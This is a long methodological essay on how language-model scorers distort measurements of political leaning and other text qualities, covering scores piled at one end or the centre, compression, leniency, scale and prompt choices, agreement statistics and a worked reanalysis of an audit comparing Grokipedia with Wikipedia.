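Comparing finished models can't show whether safety training causes centre collapse. Grok, Claude and DeepSeek differ in training text, size and method as well as caution, and any of these differences could explain why one of them calls more articles centrist. A proper test would score the same texts with versions of one model from each stage of its training. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions. They can do it with some open models, such as OLMo, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes versions from several stages.

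The test needs political texts that readers have labelled individually, along with non-political texts such as product reviews. Both sets should be about equally difficult, which the researcher can judge by how often human raters agree. Otherwise a difference between politics and product reviews might only show that political leaning is harder to recognise. Both sets should allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

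A base model may not follow a bare instruction to rate a text, so the prompt should include worked examples, with the same number at each point of the scale. Every version should get the same examples. The tuned versions should also run both with and without their usual chat format, because *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research in which the format alone reduced variety.

The results might look like these invented figures for texts that human readers placed clearly on one side:

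| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political articles scored 0 | 30% | 32% | 55% |
| Political articles marked "cannot tell" | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| Product reviews scored 0 | 28% | 29% | 38% |
| Product reviews marked "cannot tell" | 4% | 4% | 5% |

Preference training raises the share of false zeros by 23 percentage points for political articles and by 9 for reviews. The rise for reviews would be an estimate of the training's general effect, which leaves 14 points specific to politics. If the zeros had risen equally for both kinds of text, there would be no reason to suspect political caution. "Cannot tell" answers increase only slightly, so refusals would explain little of the change.

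The report should also include the calibration slope, because tuning could raise the share of zeros while making the scores more accurate. This could happen if the base model answered at random, since it would then give few zeros on a five-point scale.

Even a result like this would not show whether the cause was training in political balance or some other part of preference training. To find out, a research team could train two copies of the same model on the same comparisons, but leave out the political ones for one copy. If that copy gave fewer false zeros to political articles than the other copy did, but rated the reviews the same way, the likely cause would be rewards for balanced political answers.

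As of December 2026, no published study appears to make either comparison for political scoring, so the claim that safety training causes neutral ratings is still a hypothesis. A researcher with access only to a finished commercial model can still compare its scores for political articles with its scores for equally difficult reviews, offering "cannot tell" as an option for both. This can show that the scorer treats politics differently, but not which part of its training is responsible.

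## Finding the cause: scores piled at one end

When a scorer is uncertain and the software picks a single answer, scores can pile up at one end of the scale as easily as at the midpoint. Where they pile up depends on the direction of the scorer's bias and where the scale puts its default answer.

### How a slight tilt fills one end

Suppose a scorer judges each of 100 articles 60% likely to be right-wing, 30% likely to be centrist and 10% likely to be left-wing. Software that keeps only the most probable answer records all 100 as right-wing, for an average of +1 on a scale from -1 to +1. If the probabilities are accurate, only about 60 of the articles are right-wing and the true average is about +0.5. Averaging the three possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would give each article +0.5.

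A weaker tilt can produce the same pile. With 40% for right, 35% for centre and 25% for left, the software still records 100 articles as right-wing, although the weighted average is only +0.15. The size of the pile is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the tilt.

The same articles could also end up in the centre. With the 40-35-25 split, the centre is still the safest guess, so a scorer that tried to keep its errors small would call every article centrist. One that tried to get as many scores exactly right as possible would call every article right-wing, even if both read the articles the same way.

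Written reasoning might make a pile-up worse. Once a model has written an argument that an article is right-wing, it may give "right" a probability close to 100%, which would put the weighted average close to +1. This is still a guess for political scoring. Jo and colleagues varied how much three open models reasoned, but they measured how much the scores depended on the choice of scale, not how concentrated the scores were.

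### Scales with the default at one end

Political leaning has two opposite ends with neutral between them, while toxicity runs from none to extreme. Jo and colleagues wrote their prompts accordingly, so a news text with no sign of a leaning should get the midpoint and an online comment with no toxicity should get the lowest score. A scorer that finds no leaning or toxicity in most texts will therefore give mostly middle scores for leaning and mostly bottom scores for toxicity. The exception is a toxicity scale that runs from negative to positive, where models seem to treat 0 as the default.

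On unsigned toxicity scales that allowed decimals, the models placed 12% to 22% of 5,000 comments in the top third, compared with 43% for the human labels. The models may still have been right, because the labels record the share of readers who called a comment toxic. If all ten readers find a mildly rude comment toxic, it gets the highest possible label but deserves a fairly low score for severity.

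For other one-sided qualities, the default score is the highest one. A scorer that finds no factual errors in a summary gives it full marks for consistency, which may be why GPT-4 once gave 5 out of 5 to 100 summaries in a row.

A researcher can accidentally treat political leaning as a one-sided quality. If the prompt asks how right-wing an article is from 0 to 10, then left-wing editorials, balanced reports and football results all belong at 0. A pile of zeros would be correct, but the researcher couldn't tell from it how many of the articles lean left.

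### Generous and harsh scorers

Scorers can also favour one end of a scale from bad to good. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had chatbots mark answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, a task on which human markers agreed almost perfectly. The researchers assumed that a scorer gives the right verdict with probability P and otherwise guesses, answering "correct" with probability L. An L of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher L means leniency.

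The estimates for P and L imply the error rates in the last two columns. The share of wrong answers that a scorer accepts is (1 − P) × L, and the share of correct answers that it rejects is (1 − P) × (1 − L).

| Scorer | P | Leniency (L) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
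| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Llama 3 was almost as lenient as Llama 2 when it guessed, but it guessed much less often, so it accepted far fewer wrong answers. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to grade answers, was strict.

These models are old, and the estimates are rough. Thakur and colleagues also report that the scorers closest to human judgement tended to reject correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. Given Llama 3's figures, that could happen only if about nine in ten answers were correct.

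The leniency appeared mostly in doubtful cases. GPT-4 rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of incomplete answers, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" for Edward VI. If a political scorer has a similar tilt, it will probably show most in the scores for mildly slanted articles.

Newer scorers also give high marks on longer scales. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had a better and a worse answer, which the models rated separately. On a scale from 1 to 10, the better answers nearly always scored high, often above 8. Even the worse answers averaged between 7 and 8 with some models, including Qwen2.5 70B. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models gave both answers the same score in 43% to 69% of pairs, depending on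 the model.

Girrbach and colleagues' explanation is that most answers look good when a model has nothing to compare them with. They didn't score the same answer alone and then beside a better one, which would have tested this. An answer counted as "worse" if GPT-4 preferred the other one, so some of the "worse" answers may have deserved a 7 or 8. The ties are stronger evidence that scores are concentrated, because the models scored two answers equally even though GPT-4 preferred one of them.

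With student essays, the tendency is the reverse. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models mark nearly 40,000 essays from three collections, and every model's average was below the human one in all three. These are the differences, in points, for the most accurate model and one of the harshest:

| Essays and scale | Llama 3.1 70B, short prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, full criteria | GPT-OSS 120B, short prompt | GPT-OSS 120B, full criteria |
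|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, 1–6 | -0.39 | -0.05 | -1.47 | -0.68 |
| ELLIPSE, 1–5 | -0.66 | -0.83 | -1.57 | -1.49 |
| DREsS, 1–5 | -0.19 | -0.34 | -1.33 | -1.49 |

The full criteria made both models less harsh on ASAP, where each essay gets a single overall mark. On the other two collections, which have separate marks for qualities such as grammar and organisation, the full criteria usually made the models harsher.

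Harshness also varied within an essay. With the short prompt, Llama marked grammar in the ELLIPSE essays 1.04 points too low but cohesion only 0.12 points too low. English learners wrote these essays, but the prompt left this out. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the models may have applied the standard of an ideal native speaker. They published averages and spreads but not full distributions, so it isn't clear how many essays got the lowest possible score.

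The direction can also differ between models that mark the same texts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots with human raters on answers to Korean questions. Smaller models failed to mark down weak answers, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models were reluctant to give high marks. A researcher therefore can't assume that a scorer will be as generous or harsh as it was in another study.

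These findings matter for ratings related to leaning, such as how fair or credible an article is. A scorer that tends to score too high would rate most news as fair, and a researcher could mistake that for evidence of balanced reporting. The findings don't show which side of a left-right scale a scorer would favour.

### Little evidence of political pile-ups

As of December 2026, no published test appears to show a leading model placing most political texts at one end of a scale. The five models Jo and colleagues tested favoured the middle on all 16 scales, despite a prompt to use the endpoints when the evidence supported it.

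The clearest older case of scores piling up at one end is Gemini Pro, which in 2024 gave 35% of newspaper articles the most left-wing and libertarian score possible. The closest recent case is Llama 3.1 8B in the test by Kennedy and colleagues, but it used its three labels too evenly to produce a large pile-up.

Small shifts are better documented. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 placed news sites further left than human reviewers did, by about 1% of the scale's length.

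A scorer might also be one-sided on certain topics. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and chatbot labels for political news. Models not trained on human labels treated a positive or negative tone towards a topic as a stronger sign of ideology than people did. The effect was small, but it could tilt the scores of a collection mostly about one topic.

### Pile-up, shifted neutral point or one-sided collection

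If most scores in a collection are on the left, the scorer may have a one-end pile-up, its neutral point may have shifted, or the collection may really lean left. A balanced test set can distinguish these explanations. The table uses the earlier set of 100 articles, with 20 at each point from -2 to +2. The scorer with the shifted neutral point rates every article one point too far left, except the far-left articles, which stay at -2.

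| | Most common score | Average score | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-end pile-up | -2, for 70% of articles | -1.46 | 0.35 |
| Shifted neutral point | -2, for 40% of articles | -0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accurate scorer | None, 20% at each point | 0 | 1 |

When the neutral point has shifted, right-wing articles still score clearly higher than centrist ones, so the scores remain useful for comparing articles, but a pile-up at one end removes most of that information. If the scorer does well on the balanced set, the lean in the real collection is probably genuine.

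A large offset may show up in a very small test set. Kucia and colleagues typically needed only five ELLIPSE essays to detect that a model was too harsh, but as many as 1,460 ASAP essays to detect Llama's offset of -0.05. Five is optimistic because they added essays step by step and stopped as soon as the result was statistically significant, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Some collections really are one-sided. About half the baseball fans in the second study by Hong and colleagues rated their day 9 or 10, so even a perfect scorer would have put about half its scores there. Such a collection also affects the direction of the errors, because a scorer can't go too high for a fan who gave a 10. That may partly explain why 86% of the large errors in the team's first study were scores that were too low.

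News collections can lean too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classed 74 of the 94 outlets in a news dataset as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. It ignored neutral articles and counted an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles were labelled left than right. An outlet with 51 left-wing articles, 49 right-wing ones and 900 neutral ones would count as left-leaning. This rule can exaggerate a slight lean in the same way as software that keeps only the most probable answer.

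### Reversing the scale

If the scorer is at fault, reversing the scale can show whether it favours a number or a political side. Suppose that 70 of 100 articles score 5 on a scale from 1 (far left) to 5 (far right). The researcher scores them again with a prompt in which 1 means far right and 5 means far left. If the scores now pile up at 1, the scorer is rating the articles as far right. If they still pile up at 5, the scorer favours that number, whichever side it stands for.

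To compare individual articles, the researcher subtracts each reversed score from 6, or changes its sign if the scale is signed. When Kim and colleagues reversed a 1-to-10 scale, Gemma 4 31B matched its original scores only 62% of the time, compared with 96% when it was given the original prompt again. Match rates don't show where on the scale the scores fall, so a researcher who suspects a pile-up should also chart the raw scores from both runs.

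If scores still pile up at 5, the scorer may be favouring the last option in the list, which is usually 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by listing the scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A scorer with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS 20B chose the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no position bias.

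If these habits carry over to politics, a list that runs from far left to far right would tilt Gemma's scores to the right and GPT-OSS 20B's to the left. But choosing an option 31% of the time instead of 20% can't by itself explain 70% of scores landing at one end. Shuffling the order of the options while keeping each number's meaning would show how much of a pile comes from the options' position.

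### Swapping the parties

If the pile moves with the meaning, the scorer may be reacting to party names instead of the content. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Four models, including GPT-4o, judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each statement appeared once with no party named and once with each of four parties named, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

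Attributing a statement to the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Effects of this size could skew the results for one party's texts, but they are too small to put nearly all of those texts on one side.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people, but this depends on the calculation. The Green label raised "positive" answers by 22 points for human coders and 13.9 points for the models. The models' effect is larger (45.6 points) only in a calculation that allows for differences between statements.

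In a policy statement like these, the content stays the same when the party changes, so the score should too. In a text that praises one party and attacks the other, swapping the names reverses the leaning, so the score should change sign. Two simple calculations summarise each pair of scores on a signed scale:

tilt = (original score + swapped score) / 2

response = (original score − swapped score) / 2

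If an article that praises the right-wing party scores +2 and its swapped version scores -2, the tilt is 0 and the response is 2, as they should be. If the scores are +2 and 0, the tilt is +1 and the response is 1, which suggests that the scorer's neutral point is too far left, so texts score too far right. If both versions score +2, the response is 0, which means the scorer did not distinguish between the opposite leanings.

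Swapping the party names works best for stories that could involve either party, such as reports on polls, fundraising or corruption. In an article about abortion or gun control, the policies still point to the original party after the names change, so a score that doesn't change sign may mean the scorer has read the article correctly.

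## What concentration does to a measured leaning

Studies of political leaning usually report an average for each newspaper, party or chatbot, so a wrong label on one article matters less than the pattern of wrong labels. The *retention rate* is the share of texts on one side of the scale that the scorer also places on that side. In the examples below, left counts as -1, centre as 0 and right as +1, and the scorer gives 0 to every left or right text it mislabels.

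### Equal losses on both sides

Suppose source X publishes 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing articles, and source Y publishes the reverse. The scorer's retention rate is 30% on both sides.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source X, true | 70 | 0 | 30 | -0.40 |
| Source X, recorded | 21 | 70 | 9 | -0.12 |
| Source Y, true | 30 | 0 | 70 | +0.40 |
| Source Y, recorded | 9 | 70 | 21 | +0.12 |

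The gap between the sources falls from 0.8 to 0.24, which is 30% of its true size. Both sources stay on the correct side of zero but look much more moderate than they are.

The smaller gap is also harder to detect. Scores within each source vary less than the true labels do, but their spread shrinks proportionally less than the gap, so the gap falls from 0.87 standard deviations to 0.45. A researcher would need nearly four times as many articles to measure it with the same relative precision.

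Differences between counts of yes-or-no labels shrink for the same reason. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give the example of a value that appears in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% of sentences in news. A classifier that finds half of these sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 11.3% of manifesto sentences and 7.7% of news sentences. The difference drops from 8 percentage points to 3.6, although the average of the two counts is nearly right.

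They found the same problem in real data. Their classifier came within 1% of the total number of values that experts had marked in 14,569 sentences, but the differences it found between documents in different languages were 58% of their true size. A scorer can therefore match the reference labels' overall share of neutral scores and still understate the differences between sources.

### Unequal losses

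Now suppose a source publishes 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing articles, and the scorer labels 40% of the left-wing ones as left, only 20% of the right-wing ones as right, and the rest as centre. It records 20 articles as left, 10 as right and 70 as centre, for an average of -0.1, so a balanced source looks left-leaning. The neutral share is 70%, as it was for X and Y, so it can't be used to detect this error.

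A short formula separates the two effects. If L and R are the true shares of left-wing and right-wing texts, then

recorded average = m(R − L) + d(R + L)

where m is the average of the two retention rates and d is half the difference between them (right minus left). The first term is the true average, made smaller. The second is a false shift, which grows with the share of partisan texts. In this example, m is 0.3 and d is -0.1.

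The same scorer would put source X at -0.22 and source Y at +0.02. The gap is still 0.24 because both sources contain only partisan articles, so their scores shift by the same amount. But source Y now appears almost exactly centrist, even though 70% of its articles are right-wing.

A source's score shifts more when a larger share of its articles is partisan. A news agency with 10 left-wing, 10 right-wing and 80 centrist articles would score -0.02. It would look less left-wing than the balanced source, which scores -0.1, although the true average of both is zero.

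A scorer's errors make findings more cautious when they affect all ideologies equally. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), which reports a leftward drift in chatbots' answers to questions about the news, argues that random classifier errors would bias its results towards finding no drift. But it also acknowledges that its classifier may be more accurate for some ideologies than for others, which could create a drift where none exists.

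High accuracy does little to prevent distorted measurements. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which an AI annotator looks for bad reactions to a new drug. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model.

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
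| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. The other two made fewer mistakes, but mostly in one group of patients.

The equivalent problem in political scoring arises when the retention rate differs between sources. Suppose 70% of a broadsheet's articles are left-wing and 30% are right-wing, while a tabloid's split is 60% to 40%. If left is scored as -1 and right as 1, the true averages are -0.4 for the broadsheet and -0.2 for the tabloid. If the scorer keeps 20% of the broadsheet's labels, because its writing is restrained, and 60% of the tabloid's, and changes the rest to 0, it will record averages of -0.08 and -0.12. The tabloid now appears further left, even though the scorer treats left and right alike.

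Yeste and Rosso found that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, reversed the direction of a difference between manifestos and news. According to the experts, appeals to excitement and novelty were 4.8 percentage points more common in manifestos, but according to Gemma's labels they were 3.2 points more common in news.

### Harmless and harmful compression

Compression does little harm if every score shrinks by the same factor. Five articles whose true scores are -2, -1, 0, +1 and +2 might receive -1, -0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Their order and their correlation with any other variable, such as the size of each outlet's audience, stay the same. A researcher who counts articles beyond -1 as "strongly left-wing" would count too few, but doubling the scores would fix that.

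Giving different texts the same score is worse, because no rescaling can separate them again. If a scorer shrinks the scores of the same five articles to 30% of their true values and then rounds to whole numbers, the articles receive -1, 0, 0, 0 and +1, and the middle three can no longer be told apart. The zeros recorded for sources X and Y have the same problem, since each could stand for a left-wing or a right-wing article.

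*A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) points out that a scorer with a narrow range can show only large differences. If the scorer squeezes a scale from 1 to 10 evenly into the whole numbers 6, 7 and 8, two texts can be up to 4.5 points apart on the original scale and still get the same score.

Chatbot scorers provide examples of both kinds. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compressed the scale when they rated essays, but one of them still ranked the essays about as well as a person did. Its rank correlation with the average of the human raters was 0.481, compared with 0.483 between the human raters themselves. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because an average of several raters is less noisy than one rater.

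*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found real merging in a judge's scores, which took only about 20 different values and were identical for 67% of response pairs. GPT-5 then directly compared the responses in 3,662 pairs that had equal scores even though the reference standard favoured one response. It picked the better response 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart responses that its scores did not distinguish.

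Merging may affect only the milder cases, which makes it easy to miss. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash to choose the better of two answers or declare a tie, under increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and similar decoration. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time. But under the stricter prompts they began to declare ties between answers of moderately different quality. They did so in a set of 100 pairs, although both human annotators had preferred the same answer in 91 of them.

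A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee differences of the right size. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a chatbot and a person rated code before and after another model had made it more readable. Their rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.77), but the improvement in the chatbot's ratings was 2.8 times as large as in the person's. The study had one human rater and 20 pairs, so we can't tell from it whose estimate was wrong.

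Compression in one collection may not recur in another. *LLM Judges as Raters* grouped student essays by one person's marks, then compared the chatbots' marks in each group with a second person's, so that random errors in the human marks would not look like compression. The chatbots compressed their marks on two of the four sets of essays, did not on the third, and spread them out on the fourth.

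### The Grokipedia audit

The audit by Vlahos and colleagues shows how much the choice of scorer can matter in a real political comparison. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its chatbot Grok, and presented it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. The researchers collected both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 members of government from 145 countries.

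Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each rated every article once on a scale from -2 (strongly biased against the politician) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The scale measured favour towards a person, not left or right, so the team compared the ratings with experts' assessments of the politicians' parties to find out which ideologies each encyclopedia favoured.

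DeepSeek gave the highest share of neutral ratings and Claude the lowest, but all four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased. The table's average bias ignores direction, so -1 and +1 both count as 1.

| Judge | Neutral share | Average bias, Grokipedia | Average bias, Wikipedia | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25.0% | 0.946 | 0.707 | 0.239 | 1.34 |
| Mistral | 82.9% | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.093 | 1.48 |
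| DeepSeek | 86.9% | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.076 | 1.60 |
| Grok | 67.8% | 0.424 | 0.383 | 0.041 | 1.11 |

Vlahos and colleagues report the difference between the bias scores for Grokipedia and Wikipedia, which is largest for Claude and third largest for DeepSeek. If the gap is measured as a ratio, the two judges swap places. DeepSeek's bias scores were 60% higher for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia, and Claude's were 34% higher.

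The better measure depends on why DeepSeek gave so many zeros. If it missed the same proportion of the bias in both encyclopedias, the ratio is fairer, because the share it did detect cancels out. But if DeepSeek flagged only the most slanted articles, the ratio could exaggerate the gap, since the encyclopedias may differ more in their extreme articles than in their typical ones.

Ratios also depend on what is counted. Claude called Wikipedia articles neutral 2.3 times as often as Grokipedia articles, while DeepSeek did so only 1.07 times as often. The odds ratio avoids this problem by dividing the number of biased articles per neutral article in Grokipedia by the same figure for Wikipedia. Claude again has the highest ratio, at 3.0, followed by Mistral (1.7), DeepSeek (1.6) and Grok (1.2).

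Vlahos and colleagues conclude that relying only on Grok and DeepSeek would probably underestimate the gap, and suggest that Grok may be lenient or undiscriminating. Grok does come last on all these measures, but they all ignore the direction of the bias. The team's regression results also give each judge's average rating with the sign included:

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
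| Claude | +0.55 | +0.27 | 0.27 |
| Grok | +0.12 | -0.04 | 0.16 |
| Mistral | +0.08 | -0.07 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | +0.03 | -0.05 | 0.08 |

Grok comes second here. Its scores showed similar amounts of bias in the two encyclopedias, but the bias in Grokipedia was more favourable to the politicians, so the scores did distinguish between the encyclopedias.

The averages also weaken one of the audit's main findings, that both encyclopedias portray politicians favourably overall. For Wikipedia, the finding depends entirely on Claude's scores, because the other three judges' averages are slightly negative. When researchers average several judges, the judge whose scores are furthest from zero has the most influence on the result.

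The clearest political result is that politicians whose party was one standard deviation further to the economic right received ratings 0.22 points more favourable in Grokipedia, but practically the same ratings in Wikipedia. If the judges missed favourable and unfavourable bias equally often, the direction of this result is right but the true difference is larger. How much larger is unknown, because the figure combines four judges that used the scale very differently.

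Without human ratings, the audit can't show whether Claude reports bias in neutral articles or DeepSeek misses real bias. Human ratings would be most informative for the articles that Claude labelled biased and DeepSeek labelled neutral.

### Comparing studies that used different scorers

Suppose one team had used DeepSeek to audit only Grokipedia, and another had used Claude to audit only Wikipedia. Their published averages would have been 0.20 and 0.71, and a reader would have concluded that Wikipedia was about 3.5 times as biased. Yet each judge scored Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia when it rated both.

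Two scorers can have similar correlations with human ratings but very different average marks, because adding a constant to every mark doesn't change a correlation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 chatbots marked 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All their correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it.

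Yang and Wang tested how much the choice of scorer matters by having eight models relabel the texts from two published studies. The first was a trial of a literacy programme for American schoolchildren. Human marks had given an effect of 0.44 on the children's writing, while the models' scores gave 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS 120B's scores correlated best with the human marks (0.73), but Gemma 3 27B's, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the original effect.

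The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original human coders found that it does, by about 0.24. Coding by two GPT-OSS models led to the same conclusion, but coding by Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B led to the opposite one. Yang and Wang don't report whether any model overused one label, so concentration is only one possible cause of the difference.

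This variation also lets a researcher choose a scorer that gives the desired result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tried many combinations of model and prompt on comparisons with no true difference. In 94.4% of these comparisons, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. The figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. Researchers should therefore choose the scorer and prompt before they see the results, and then repeat the main analysis with a second scorer.

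### Trends over time

A constant retention rate flattens a trend without changing its direction. If a newspaper's leaning shifts from -0.2 to -0.6 over ten years, a scorer that keeps 30% of the labels on each side and puts the rest at the midpoint records a shift from -0.06 to -0.18.

Unequal retention can create a false trend. Suppose a newspaper always publishes equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing articles, but together these rise from 20% of its output to 80% in an election year. The scorer that keeps 40% of left-wing labels and 20% of right-wing ones would record a leftward move from -0.02 to -0.08, although the newspaper has only become more political.

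The retention rate can also vary with the texts. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that its models used some labels too often and others too rarely, and warns that such errors can distort trends. If nineteenth-century speeches were harder for a model to interpret and it labelled more of them neutral, later debates would appear more polarised even if they were not.

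Labelling one sample by hand doesn't remove this risk. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) classified 17.7 million tweets and used a single set of human-labelled tweets to correct every month's figure. That correction assumes the classifier makes the same errors throughout the period, but new slang or a new controversy could change them.

Changing the model partway through a series of measurements can distort the results more than any of these. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a school switched versions between two years, its students' marks would fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if their writing had not changed.

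### Agreement when most answers are neutral

Two scorers that call nearly everything neutral will usually agree, even if they ignore the texts. If each gives 90% of articles a 0 and 5% each a -1 and a +1, at random, they will agree on 81.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the scorers agree on 85% of the articles, kappa is only 0.19. If each scorer had rated half the articles neutral and a quarter partisan towards each side, the agreement expected by chance would have been 37.5%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

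Kappa can be very low even when raters nearly always agree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed on 92.6% of items, but kappa was 0.067 because almost every item had the same label. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), both annotators gave every item a 5 on one question, so the statistics that depend on variation were undefined.

Some researchers then report an adjusted kappa called PABAK, which assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. With two labels, it equals twice the observed agreement, minus 1. PABAK is reasonable if the items really are alike, but it hides concentration. Two scorers that answered 0 to everything would get a perfect PABAK of 1.

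Agreement within one point is also weak evidence on a short scale. In the Grokipedia audit, all four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, but their ratings were within one point of each other for 88%. The scale ran from -2 to +2, so a judge that always answered 0 would be within one point of every rating except the two extremes.

It helps to look at the texts that at least one scorer did not call neutral. *Clash of Languages* compared two candidate judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, on the same 2,419 pairs of political answers. Gemini called 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini 97.2%, with a kappa of 0.28. These figures imply that they agreed on about 88% of the pairs.

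They also imply that GPT-5.4-mini flagged about 68 pairs as uneven, and that Gemini flagged nearly all of those and almost 280 more. Of the pairs that at least one model flagged, only about 19% were flagged by both. The models apparently differed mainly in how uneven a pair had to be before they flagged it, which neither the kappa nor the raw agreement shows. The researchers read 12 of the disagreements and sided with Gemini in 11, but 12 cases are too few to establish the true rate.

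Comparisons with human labels have the same weakness. Desai and colleagues found that social scientists most often validate a scorer with percentage agreement or a correlation. If 80% of a collection is neutral, a scorer that rates everything neutral will match 80% of the labels. In one case, humans labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts. If 80% of those 50 had been neutral, about ten would have been partisan, too few to estimate the retention rate on either side.

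## Choosing the scale and writing the prompt

Researchers usually pick a rating scale by habit, but the choice changes the scores. Jo and colleagues measured this effect by having five models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) rate the same texts on 16 scales. The models rated the political leaning of the 1,700 MBIC sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, were signed or unsigned, and allowed decimals or only whole numbers.

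The team converted every score to a common range and compared scales that differed in only one feature. It also divided the range into thirds, which represent left, centre and right for political scores.

| Feature changed | Average shift, as a share of the scale's length | Texts that moved to another third |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers or decimals | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 9.8% | 18.2% |
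| Signed or unsigned | 8.5% | 20.3% |

The type of text mattered more than which feature changed. Between 29% and 40% of toxicity ratings moved to another third of the scale, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. The study never had a model rate the same text twice on the same scale, so we can't tell how many of these ratings would have moved anyway.

The fairly low figure for politics is not evidence of accuracy, because a scorer that gave every text the midpoint would never move a text to another third. Depending on the scale, the models put 44% to 67% of the political sentences in the middle third, but only 8% to 27% of the film reviews.

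The middle third also isn't the same as a neutral score. On whole-number scales, it covers these answers:

| Scale | Answers counted as centre |
|---|---|
| -1 to +1 | 0 |
| -2 to +2 | 0 |
| -5 to +5 | -1, 0 and +1 |
| -10 to +10 | -3 to +3 |

A model that answers -3 on the longest scale has rated the text as leaning left, but the analysis counts the text as centrist. Some texts that changed category when the number of points changed may therefore have received much the same judgement each time.

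### What good results on sentiment can't show

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared chatbot scores with human ratings of the same sentences, which Grok 4.1 had written. Ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, and 15 people rated each of 521 others for toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten models then scored the sentences with every combination of four scales and three prompt lengths, which made 120 designs per task.

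| Difference from human ratings, in points from 1 to 7 | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a design's average score | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Typical error for a single sentence | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Designs whose average was off by more than 0.2 | 1% | 32% |

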